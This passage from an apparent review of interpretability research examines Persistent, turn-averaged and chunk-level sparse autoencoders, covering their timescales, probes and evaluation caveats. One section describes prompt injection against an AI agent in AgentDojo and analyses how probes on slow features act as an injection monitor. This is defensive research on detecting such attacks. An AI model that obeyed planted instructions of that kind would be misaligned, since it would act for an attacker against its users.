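| | dough | rose | and | the | oven | warmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| State if λ = 0.1 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.00 | 0.90 |
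| State if λ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 1.49 |

The factor $1-\lambda_j$ keeps the state from growing without limit. If the evidence were 10 at every token, the state would settle at 10 for any λ. But after a single firing, the slow version reaches only 1. A slow feature therefore needs repeated or much stronger evidence to contribute as much as a fast one.

Training favors using the state because the sparsity limit applies only to the evidence. With λ = 0.9, the baking feature still contributes at "rose" and "and" without using any of the 20 or so places available for new evidence. When the subject changes, however, the decoder keeps adding the baking direction until the state has faded. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no way to reset a state at such a point.

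### Most features fade within a few tokens

After $n$ tokens, a share $\lambda^n$ of the original contribution remains in the state. The half-life is therefore $\ln(0.5)/\ln\lambda$ tokens.

| λ | Where this value occurs | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Median feature, Pythia-160M | 0.3 |
| 0.44 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | Chosen for comparison | 7 |
| 0.92 | Slowest of five published slow features, Gemma-2-2B | 8 |
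| 0.99 | Chosen for comparison | 69 |
| 0.999 | The ceiling | 693 |

On Pythia-160M, about 95% of the features lose more than half of their state at every step. Even the examples that Luo and colleagues present as among the slowest 1% are slow only compared with other features. The five from Gemma-2-2B have half-lives of about 3 to 8 tokens. Three of the five from Pythia have a λ of about 0.37 or 0.38, which is below the 95th percentile, so they can't belong to the slowest 1%.

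A topic can last for hundreds of tokens. A feature with a half-life of 8 tokens can follow it only if new evidence of the topic keeps arriving, and its state then acts as an average over roughly the last dozen tokens. This keeps the feature active through words such as "and" and "the", but it doesn't store what the text established a page ago.

Training used sequences of 256 tokens, which makes much longer timescales hard to learn. Starting from zero with constant evidence, a feature at the ceiling would reach less than a quarter of its full strength by the end of a sequence. When Luo and colleagues varied the sequence length from 32 to 512 tokens, the median λ rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. Starting the coefficients at different values also made little difference. But these summaries stop at the 95th percentile, while the main experiments use the slowest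 1% of features, where sequence length could matter more.

When the researchers gave the whole dictionary one shared coefficient λ, it settled at about 0.04, which is almost no carry-over. When each feature had its own λ, a minority became slower. The learned values also seem to reflect something in the language model, since features with a higher λ had higher empirical persistence, meaning that the activation stayed raised along their directions for longer.

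Larger models had slower features, with the median λ across seven Pythia models rising from 0.13 for the 160-million-parameter model to 0.34 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track longer dependencies. But every SAE had the same dictionary size and was allowed about 20 new features per token, even though larger models have longer activation vectors. Having fewer new features relative to the vector's length makes carried-over features more useful, which could raise λ even if the models tracked context equally well.

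### Reconstruction with and without the leftovers

The state contains far more active features than the evidence because old evidence fades gradually. Luo and colleagues tested whether reconstruction depends on this fading evidence by restricting each decoder to the largest entries at each token.

| Model | SAE | New features per token | Entries in the state or code | FVE, all entries | FVE, 40 largest | FVE, 20 largest |
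|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.929 |
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 19.1 | 19.1 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.922 |
| Pythia-160M | Persistent | 22.3 | 475.5 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 19.7 | 19.7 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 19.9 | 19.9 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Persistent | 22.6 | 559.5 | 0.725 | 0.718 | 0.689 |

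Most of the several hundred entries contribute little to reconstruction. On Gemma, cutting the state to 20 entries lowers explained variance by a modest 3.6 percentage points, leaving it 2.8 points below BatchTopK with the same cut. TFA loses far more when its decoder reads only 20 entries. The cut tests only reconstruction, though, so the 20 largest entries may or may not include the slow features.

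Overall, the Persistent SAE does no better than BatchTopK on Gemma, although it has a running state and about 15% more new features per token. The difference on Pythia is negligible. This fits the earlier finding that the previous token's code removes less than 1% of the error a standard SAE leaves. If past evidence improves reconstruction so little, a high λ would barely reduce the loss for most features. The training data could also have hurt the Persistent SAE's performance, because each of its batches came from eight continuous texts, whereas the BatchTopK SAE trained on shuffled tokens from many texts.

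### Smooth states from uneven evidence

On Gemma-2-2B, slow features have smoother states but are harder to describe. The table compares the slowest 1% (164 features) with the fastest half and with an ordinary SAE.

| Features | Smoothness of the state | Smoothness of the evidence or code | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest 1% | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Fastest 50% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
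| BatchTopK, all | – | 0.14 | 0.87 |

The evidence for the slow features jumps more than the evidence for the fast ones, so the slow features' smoothness comes from the running state, as Luo and colleagues point out. When a feature starts from an empty state, the state jumps by only $1-\lambda$ times as much as the evidence. The ratio of the unrounded scores, 0.034 to 0.263, suggests a typical λ of very roughly 0.87 for the slow group, or a half-life of about 5 tokens. Some of the 164 features could be much slower.

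The description scores come from the evidence, so the two advantages belong to different quantities. The judge used descriptions such as "terms related to cosmology" to predict, with some success, where a feature receives new evidence, but didn't use them to predict the smooth state. Someone who interprets the state at the word "and" has to assume that the description still applies there.

The published examples mostly fit the expected division between slow features for topics and fast features for particular words or phrases. On Gemma, slow features respond to passages about cosmology or ethnic conflict, and fast ones respond to phrases such as "all of" or to "In" at the start of sentences. But one fast feature, with a λ of only 0.001, responds to software licences, which seem like a topic. A legal notice may repeat words such as "License" so often that the feature gains little from a running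 state.

### Why slow features fire at punctuation

To find out where features receive new evidence, Luo and colleagues divided them into five equal groups by λ. For each group, they compared how often its features fired on each kind of token with how common that kind was in the text. Slow features fired disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions. At least three quarters of the features in Pythia's slowest group have a λ of about 0.44 or less, so this finding isn't limited to features with long timescales.

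One explanation is that language models gather context at such tokens. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly minor tokens, such as punctuation and determiners, carry a surprising amount of context. Removing stopwords, articles and commas consistently lowered performance on MMLU and on BABILong-4k, a test of understanding over long texts. If the activation at a comma summarises the clause before it, an encoder given only that activation can still have good evidence of the topic.

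The explanation may not hold equally for every model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened on punctuation tokens to test whether they were necessary and sufficient for preserving performance. The tokens were both necessary and sufficient in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek, and neither in Gemma. This weakens the idea that Gemma relies on punctuation to store context, though a comma's activation could still contain a readable summary that the model doesn't need.

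The sparsity limit is another possible reason. A word such as "oven" needs features for its own meaning, while a comma needs few, so features for the context have less competition there. A slow feature also doesn't have to pick up evidence at every word, because its state carries evidence from the comma over to the following words. Comparing punctuation with other tokens that have equally few strong features would help separate this explanation from the first.

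### Finding the subject without labels

Luo and colleagues used λ to search for features that track the subject of a text. They ran the same subject probe on the Persistent SAE's state that they had run on the BatchTopK codes. The joined exam questions covered abstract algebra, astronomy, business ethics, computer security and European history. Training and testing used different source documents, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising which document belonged to which subject.

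The researchers varied how many features the probe could use and the order in which they added them. One order started with the slowest features. Another used the labels to favour features whose average state was much higher in one subject than in the others. The probe identified the subject nearly as well with the slowest-first order as with the label-based one. On Gemma-2-2B, the slowest 0.5% of features (82 features) gave an AUC of 0.79, the slowest 1% gave 0.80, and all 16,384 gave 0.83. A random 1% gave 0.56, barely above guessing.

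This result is useful for someone who doesn't know in advance which subjects a text will cover. But a random set of features is a weak baseline, because many features in a large dictionary are nearly always zero and give a probe little information. The slow features might do better partly because they are active more often. Random features with the same firing frequency would be a fairer comparison, and Luo and colleagues use such a control in another experiment.

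In that experiment, the researchers looked for each feature's partners, the eight features that most often fire within 16 tokens of it. Some of these groups had clear topics, such as sports or clinical studies. The researchers then followed one document with another on either the same subject or a different one. In the second document, the partners of features that had been active in the first were more active when the subject stayed the same, and this difference lasted up to 256 tokens. The features themselves showed a smaller difference.

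The difference could last without any carry-over, because a second document about physics contains new physics words that would make the same features fire again. But the groups suggest that the Persistent SAE spreads a subject over many features. The results combine 82 or more features, so they don't show that any single feature represents a subject.

### How much a moving average achieves

A running state retains recent evidence by design, so it would contain some subject information even if training had learned nothing useful about time. On the four-sentence text that Luo and colleagues also used to test the T-SAE, the state of the slow features was 0.57 more similar within a subject than across subjects, compared with 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level codes. For the evidence of the same slow features, the difference was only 0.03, so the clear blocks in the similarity map come almost entirely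 from averaging.

As with TFA, averaging alone could create some of these blocks. A better test would use a text that returns to its first subject after an interruption. If the features represent biology, for example, the biology passages before and after the interruption should have similar states even though they share no recent tokens.

The running average of BatchTopK codes on Gemma is a harder test because it applies the same state update to a standard SAE's codes. One version used the same fixed λ for all features, and another learned a separate λ for each feature after the SAE was trained.

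| State | Order of features | FVE | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no averaging | Random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, fixed λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, λ learned afterwards | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

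With all features available, the plain moving average scores 0.91 and the Persistent SAE 0.83. Fixed values of 0.5 and 0.99 also do better than the Persistent SAE, scoring 0.85 and 0.87. A moving average retains for a while every word that hints at the subject, but most of the Persistent SAE's word-specific features fade immediately, since carrying them over would harm the reconstruction.

The moving average severely harms reconstruction. At λ = 0.9 it explains only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a newly trained decoder, because it mixes the current word with earlier ones. Someone who only wants to track the subject could keep the original code for reconstruction and compute the average separately. The low explained variance matters only if a single state has to be used for both tracking and reconstruction.

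The Persistent SAE's clearest advantage is that it concentrates the subject in a few features that can be identified by their λ. Learning λ after training did not achieve this, since the slowest 1% of features had an AUC of only 0.55. Luo and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the timescales have to be learned together, because otherwise the state only prolongs features designed for single tokens. This is plausible, but the coefficients learned after training came from only three passes over 890,000 tokens, while the Persistent SAE was trained on about 500 million. Ranking the BatchTopK features by empirical persistence and averaging the top 1% would be another way to test whether joint training is necessary.

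### Monitoring for prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A monitor that detects the instructions may need to keep track of them until the agent acts, so Luo and colleagues tried slow features on this task. They used transcripts of a Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct agent handling banking, travel and workspace tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for such attacks.

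They kept only failed attacks, in which the agent read the injection but didn't do what the attacker wanted. A successful attack often includes an obvious act, such as sending money, which a monitor could flag without detecting the injection. They compared the failed attacks with transcripts that had no injection.

The researchers then ran the transcripts through Gemma-2-2B as an external monitor. They trained probes on its features at the last token of the untrusted text and tested the same probes up to 350 tokens later. At that last token, probes on the Persistent SAE's evidence and on the standard SAEs were right 94% to 97% of the time. At later tokens, the accuracy of these probes fell towards chance, while the probe on the slow features' state remained informative.

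The state itself probably didn't carry the signal that far. With λ = 0.92, less than 2% of the original contribution remains after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. Even with λ = 0.99, only 3% remains after 350 tokens. Keeping half over that distance would require a λ of about 0.998, so unless some of the 164 slow features have a λ close to the ceiling, the features must have received new evidence from the tokens in between.

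New evidence could come from Gemma's own activations, if attention keeps bringing information about the injection forward, or from later text that differs between the two kinds of transcript. For example, an agent that declines an attacker's request may mention it, and excluding successful attacks doesn't remove such remarks. Replacing the text after the injection with the same neutral passage in every transcript would distinguish these possibilities. The comparison of probes also didn't include the moving average of a standard SAE, which would be a natural baseline.

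The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects the monitor's answer. They cut each transcript at various distances from the untrusted text and asked Gemma whether it should be flagged for prompt injection. For each kind of SAE, they combined the decoder directions of the 128 features that mattered most to the probe and scaled the resulting vector to 10% of the length of Gemma's activation at the last token of the question. They added the vector to that activation in one run and subtracted it in another. They defined the effect as half the difference between the two runs in Gemma's preference for "yes" over "no". The slow features had the largest effect, and it was positive at every distance. The effects for the fast features and the standard SAEs were near zero or negative.

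This supports a causal role for the direction, but it is weak evidence about how long the signal lasts, because the researchers added the vector at the question whether or not any trace of the injection remained there. Without the intervention, Gemma's preference for "yes" barely distinguished attacks from harmless transcripts (AUC 0.51). The vector might simply make "yes" more likely. Asking an unrelated yes-or-no question with the same intervention would check for this.

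Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only the monitor's answers and did not show an effect on the agent's actions. The activations came from Gemma reading a finished transcript, so the study also can't show whether Llama represented the injection similarly or why it didn't comply. Answering those questions would require training a Persistent SAE on the agent's own activations and intervening before the agent chooses its next action.

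## Features trained on whole turns and chunks

The Persistent SAE gathers evidence about a text one token at a time. A simpler approach is to average the activations over a whole passage and encode the average once. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) did this on a small scale, with 256 features for GPT-2 Medium. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applied it to chatbot conversations, where each passage is one turn, everything a speaker writes before the other replies.

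One of their reasons was that conceptual features in a standard SAE often fire at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens. They give no numbers for this, but some automated descriptions in their appendix illustrate it. One standard feature fires on prepositions and conjunctions in invented factual stories, and another on punctuation in flowery literary prose. Both seem to depend on something that lasts for a whole passage, but they fire only on certain kinds of token. The T-SAE's loss, which rewards agreement between neighbouring tokens, would discourage this pattern. A turn average doesn't depend on where in the turn the evidence appears.

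### Averaging before encoding

For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, the turn-averaged SAE receives the mean activation and learns to reconstruct it:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\bar{x} - \hat{x}(\bar{x})\|^2$$

The encoder, decoder and loss are those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

Averaging the activations in a turn weakens the directions for individual words but preserves a direction that all the tokens share. Suppose a turn about baking has 100 tokens, all different words, and each activation contains the baking direction with strength 0.3 and a direction for the current word with strength 3. An SAE limited to one feature per token will represent the word every time, so the baking feature never fires. In the average, baking still has strength 0.3 but each word has only 0.03, so an SAE limited to one feature will represent baking. Averaging weakens frequent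 words less. If "the" made up 8 of the 100 tokens, it would have strength 0.24 in the average, nearly as much as baking. Words also stay stronger in short turns, because each one has a larger share of the average.

Der and colleagues used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and the assistant's turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The SAE had 32,768 features, with about 128 active per turn. For comparison, they trained a standard SAE of the same size on individual tokens. The data contained about 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, or roughly 170 tokens per turn. A standard SAE with 128 active features per token therefore produces over 21,000 feature activations for an average turn.

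They also trained a nested SAE, which handles turns and tokens with one dictionary. Its first 16,384 features have to reconstruct the turn average, while the full dictionary reconstructs each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\|x_t - \hat{x}(x_t)\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\bar{x} - \hat{x}_{H}(\bar{x})\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_H$ uses only the first group of features, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. The loss resembles that of a Matryoshka SAE, except that the smaller group has a different target.

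| SAE | Normalised error on turn averages | Normalised error on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Standard | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested SAE is nearly as good as each specialist on that specialist's own task. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE has an error above 1, which is worse than always returning zero, so its encoder can't be used to identify which tokens contributed to a feature. The paper doesn't report FVE. Averages of long turns probably resemble one another more than single activations do, so part of the low error of 0.097 may come from reproducing what all turns have in common.

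### A wrong answer to a digit puzzle

In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. Der and colleagues compared which features of each SAE were active on this reply. For the standard SAE, they added up each feature's strength over the tokens and kept the 128 features with the highest totals.

The turn-averaged SAE had a feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stated numerical errors. The standard SAE's top features included some for digit sums and numerical reasoning, but the researchers found none for errors. The nested SAE also had a feature for wrong answers to puzzles.

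The descriptions may overstate what the turn-averaged features detect. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote them from the 25 turns on which each feature fired most strongly. If chatbots usually get such puzzles wrong, a feature for the type of puzzle would have mostly wrong answers among its top examples, so it would get the same description as a feature for errors. Replacing "95" with "88" in the reply would test this, because the change should turn off or greatly weaken a feature for errors but hardly affect one for the type of puzzle.

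The researchers picked the example by hand from about 316,000 turns because it showed a clear contrast. They chose their long examples similarly, picking two from about 50 documents. These had 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, about 150 times as many as the average training turn. For a research paper about rendering grass, the turn-averaged SAE had features for computer graphics and machine learning research that were missing from the standard SAE's list. It also had a feature for video game tips and lore, which fits the paper only loosely. The examples show that the features can still be useful on much longer texts, but they don't show how often this happens.

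### Identifying a text and describing it

For a larger comparison, Der and colleagues used 2,000 turns that the SAEs had not been trained on. They combined the token-level codes of the standard and nested SAEs into one list per turn, either by adding up each feature's strengths (sum pooling) or by taking its highest strength (max pooling).

In the identification test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the feature descriptions for a turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. In the description tests, Sonnet first summarised the turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, persona and level of certainty. It then judged which feature list covered the summary more completely, first in pairs and then by ranking all five lists. A fourth test replaced the judge with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to measure how close the feature descriptions were to the 24 fields.

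| Features | Correct turn out of ten | Pairwise comparisons won | Average rank out of five | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Standard, max | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Standard, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, max | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The rankings reverse because the tasks depend on different information. If only one of ten texts mentions mastitis, a feature for that word is enough to identify the text, but it doesn't indicate the text's tone or purpose. A feature for friendly medical advice covers several fields of the summary, but it may fit three of the ten texts. Averaging over the turn weakens the signal from the rare words that make identification easy.

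Most of the 24 fields also concern properties of a whole reply, so the description tests suit features trained on whole replies. These tests are a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know what a reply is like. The identification test suggests that the turn-averaged features contain less information overall, and the description tests don't show otherwise.

### What depends on the judge and the pooling rule

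The 87.9% is an average over four opponents, one of which lost nearly all its comparisons. The turn-averaged SAE won 79.7% of comparisons against the standard SAE with max pooling, but this figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In an appendix, they varied the judge and whether they supplied the beginning of its answer (prefilling).

| Judge | Turn-averaged wins against standard, max |
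|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with prefilling | 50.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 67.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 with prefilling | 84.4% |

Der and colleagues consider Sonnet unreliable with prefilling because its verdicts were close to chance. The other three settings favour the turn-averaged SAE, so the direction of the result is fairly robust, but its size is not. The appendix also gives 74.8% for the setting reported as 79.7% in the main text, without explanation. In a shorter account in *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson report 77% and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

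The embedding test also ranks the turn-averaged features best at describing a turn, but the rest of its ranking mostly differs from the pairwise judge's. It places the nested SAE with sum pooling second and the standard SAE with max pooling last, whereas the pairwise judge placed them fourth and second. Both tests rely on the same feature descriptions, which Claude wrote from whole turns for the turn-averaged SAE and from passages with individual tokens marked for the standard SAE. Descriptions written from whole turns tend to sound more like a summary of a turn, even if the features are equally broad.

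A list of 128 features leaves out most of what a standard SAE finds in a turn, so the pooling rule determines which features are kept. Suppose a feature for "flour" has strength 12 on one token, and a feature for a cheerful tone has strength 1 on 60 tokens. Max pooling ranks "flour" first, with 12 against 1, while sum pooling ranks the tone first, with 60 against 12. For this reason, *CASPER* (2025), a system for finding scientific papers, uses max pooling for individual words and sum pooling for research concepts that are important throughout a document.

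Neither sum pooling nor max pooling is best for every task. *Latent Terms* (2026) found that sum pooling of SAE codes worked better than max pooling for document search, and attributed this to repeated weak activations, which max pooling discards. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in text. Max pooling was best for the social and governance tasks, while the last token's activation alone was best for the environmental task. In Der and colleagues' results, max pooling did better for the standard SAE in pairwise judging, but sum pooling did slightly better in the five-way ranking.

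### Tracing effects between turns

Using one code per turn makes it easier to trace how features influence one another, because the attribution graph is smaller. Each node in the graph is an active feature, and each link estimates how much one feature affects another in a later layer. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 features, the graph has about 5,000 nodes with one code per turn and 128,000 with one code per token.

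The turn-averaged SAE produces more compact graphs, but not more accurate ones. Der and colleagues checked the estimated links between features by adding a feature's direction throughout a turn and measuring the change in later features. The signs of the effects were almost always right for all three SAEs, but the estimated sizes were less accurate for the turn-averaged SAE than for the other two. The nested SAE accounted for the largest share of the model's computation. In another test, eight questions each targeted one paragraph of a long system prompt. The estimated influence of the targeted paragraph rose every time, but by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and by about the same amount for every SAE.

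### Chunks and their neighbours

Conversations come with turns, but most texts don't. In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), extended the method to ordinary documents by cutting them into chunks of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. They took pairs of adjacent chunks from the same document and ran each chunk through the language model separately, so attention couldn't carry information from one to the other. They then averaged the activations in each chunk and trained three kinds of SAE:

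- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives, like a turn-averaged SAE.
- Cross-Chunk receives one chunk's average and predicts the average of its neighbour.
- Joint-Chunk does both, and uses only the first half of its dictionary to predict the neighbour.

Cross-Chunk's target makes content that lasts across chunks more useful than detail specific to one chunk. Suppose a chunk's average is (4, 3), where the first number represents the topic and the second an incident described only in that chunk. If the neighbouring chunk has the same topic but its second number is unrelated and averages zero, the best prediction for the neighbour is (4, 0). A feature for the incident would use part of the sparsity budget without improving the prediction. This is close to the slowness principle, applied to neighbouring chunks instead of moments.

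The researchers also trained a dense network to make the same prediction, and it explained about 68% of the variance in the neighbour's average. Joint-Chunk explained up to 67% with a sparse code. This suggests that much of what distinguishes one chunk average from another lasts beyond the chunk, and that sparse features can represent nearly all of what the dense network could predict. But the training text came from the Pile, so much of this figure may come from recognising the type of document, such as program code or a scientific paper, and less from recognising its topic.

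All the SAEs used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and a budget of 128. Wang and colleagues trained BatchTopK and T-SAE baselines on the same billion tokens. When a test needed one code per chunk, they averaged the baselines' token codes after thresholding. For the chunk-level SAEs, they averaged the activations before encoding them. As in the baking example, this order can determine whether a weak but steady signal survives. The order also mattered for detecting false statements by language models. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that max pooling did worse than averaging in nine of twelve cases on raw activations, but better in all twelve when a small network first extracted features from each token.

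### Classifying 1,000 features at random

Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and asked how many represent a high-level concept. Most of the tests so far start with a concept or with the features that are active on a text. For each feature, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages from different documents on which the feature fired strongly, without being told which SAE the feature came from. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

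The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk features, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the T-SAE. With 1,000 features per SAE, the sampling error is about three percentage points at most, so the gap between chunks and tokens on this test is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The T-SAE's result is surprising because its training is supposed to favour features that represent meaning. However, the contrastive loss applies to only a fifth of its features, and the paper doesn't give a separate score for them.

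Even 17.2% of a 65,536-feature dictionary is about 11,000 features, though many may be near-duplicates. By this standard, ordinary SAEs have plenty of high-level features, but features for words and formatting outnumber them. Nearly two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features failed, which suggests that averaging leaves a good deal of surface detail.

The judge didn't receive activation values. If the token that triggered a standard feature wasn't marked either, the judge had to search ten whole passages for what they had in common, which is harder than judging a feature that describes the passages as a whole. In a separate test of how well descriptions predict when features fire, the model that wrote the descriptions was instructed not to look for a trigger token, which suits chunk-level features better than token-level ones. One language model made all the judgements, and no people checked a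 sample of them.

### Related passages and missing cue words

The retrieval test ranked 749 candidate passages by how similar their SAE codes were to those of a given passage. The target was a passage from the same document that shared few words with the original. It ranked in the top five in 77.0% of cases with Cross-Chunk, compared with 64.1% with the T-SAE, the better of the two token-level methods.

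The poor identification score of turn-averaged features doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because the tasks are different. Der and colleagues' judge had to recognise the same turn, where a rare word helps. Here the task is to match two different passages, and a rare word that appears in only one of them doesn't help. Cross-Chunk had also trained on almost the same task, predicting one passage from another in the same document. Its lead is therefore good evidence that the training works, but weaker evidence that its features represent topics. Features that represent format or style could also match two passages.

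A test on scientific papers from eight fields separates the effect of averaging from the effect of predicting a neighbour. The table shows how well each SAE's codes grouped the papers by field. Neighbour purity is the share of a paper's nearest neighbours that are in its field. The silhouette score compares distances within a field with distances to other fields, and higher is better.

| Measure | BatchTopK | T-SAE | Mean-Chunk | Cross-Chunk |
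|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour purity | 66.7% | 67.8% | 66.6% | 70.6% |
| Silhouette score | 0.086 | 0.102 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| Later papers assigned to the right field | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk is no better than BatchTopK on any of the three, although it has twice the share of high-level features. For grouping texts by field, averaging the codes of a standard SAE seems to work as well as training an SAE on averages. The modest improvement comes from predicting the neighbour.

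Ma and colleagues had found that reasoning features often respond to words such as "wait", and Wang and colleagues also examined this problem. They had a language model write passages for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which means revising a plan after meeting an obstacle. For each SAE and kind of reasoning, they chose one feature and a firing threshold. They then tested the feature on passages rewritten to remove either the cue words or the reasoning while keeping the other.

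Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the passages that backtrack without cue words, while the features from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. This is the clearest sign that a chunk-level feature can follow something other than vocabulary. But the rewriting was tailored to the token-level SAEs. The passages without reasoning had to include words that had activated the BatchTopK and T-SAE features, and the passages without cues had to omit such words. Nobody identified and removed the words or phrases that most strongly activate the Mean-Chunk feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test around the baselines, but argue that users want to find reasoning that lacks the usual cue words.

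The overall score for the five kinds of reasoning is the average of two rates: how often features fire on reasoning without the cue words, and how often they don't fire on cue words without the reasoning. A feature that never fires would score 50%, with 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the T-SAE scored 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. The T-SAE's score means that its features fired on at least 48% of the passages that had only the cue words. On the original passages, however, the T-SAE detected more reasoning than any other SAE.

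The comparison also depends on the scoring rule, since the researchers scored each document by its strongest token or chunk. When they averaged the BatchTopK codes over 128-token chunks before scoring and reset the thresholds, detection of backtracking in the original passages fell by 31 percentage points, and rejection of passages with only the cue words rose by 24 points.

### A high average need not be a lasting signal

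A few strong activations can count as much as a steady signal in an average, as with the averaged codes in Bussmann and colleagues' probes. A feature with a strength of 1 on all 100 tokens of a turn has the same average as one with a strength of 10 on ten tokens and 0 on the rest. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about sentence vectors in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*. The order of the activations doesn't affect the average either. A feature trained on averages therefore describes a span, but it may not represent anything that changes slowly within it.

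In the digit puzzle, for example, the wrong answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95" contains no error until its last word. If the turn-averaged feature detects the error, most of its evidence may come from the end of the sentence, unless the model had settled on the wrong answer earlier. In Der and colleagues' figures, the feature covers every token equally only because it has one value for the whole turn.

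Projecting each token's activation onto the feature's direction would show whether the signal is steady or concentrated in a few tokens. The nested SAE offers a more direct test because it encodes individual tokens with features trained on averages. When the researchers ranked its features by their summed strengths, about 99% of the top 128 came from the group trained on turns. They could have measured how long each of these features stays active, but they report only pooled results.

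Wang and colleagues measure persistence only between chunks. They count how often a feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks and subtract the rate for chunks from different documents. Cross-Chunk had the highest score. A standard SAE feature counts as firing in a chunk if it fires on any token there, so the score doesn't measure persistence within a chunk. The method also gives common features higher scores. A feature that stays on throughout half of all documents scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while one that stays on throughout 1% of them scores 0.01 − 0.0001, or about 0.01, although both persist equally well.

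All these methods require the span boundaries in advance. The chat format marks the turns, and Wang and colleagues chose their chunk lengths without regard to content. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes one step of a solution at a time, given the steps before it, but its input text is also already divided. If an assistant's turn begins with a bread recipe and ends with advice on a rental contract, the turn-averaged code may contain features for both. The code would be the same if the two subjects alternated sentence by sentence, provided the average activation was the same. Shorter spans would locate the change more precisely, but each word would then have a larger share of the average, which would retain more of the detail that averaging is meant to remove.
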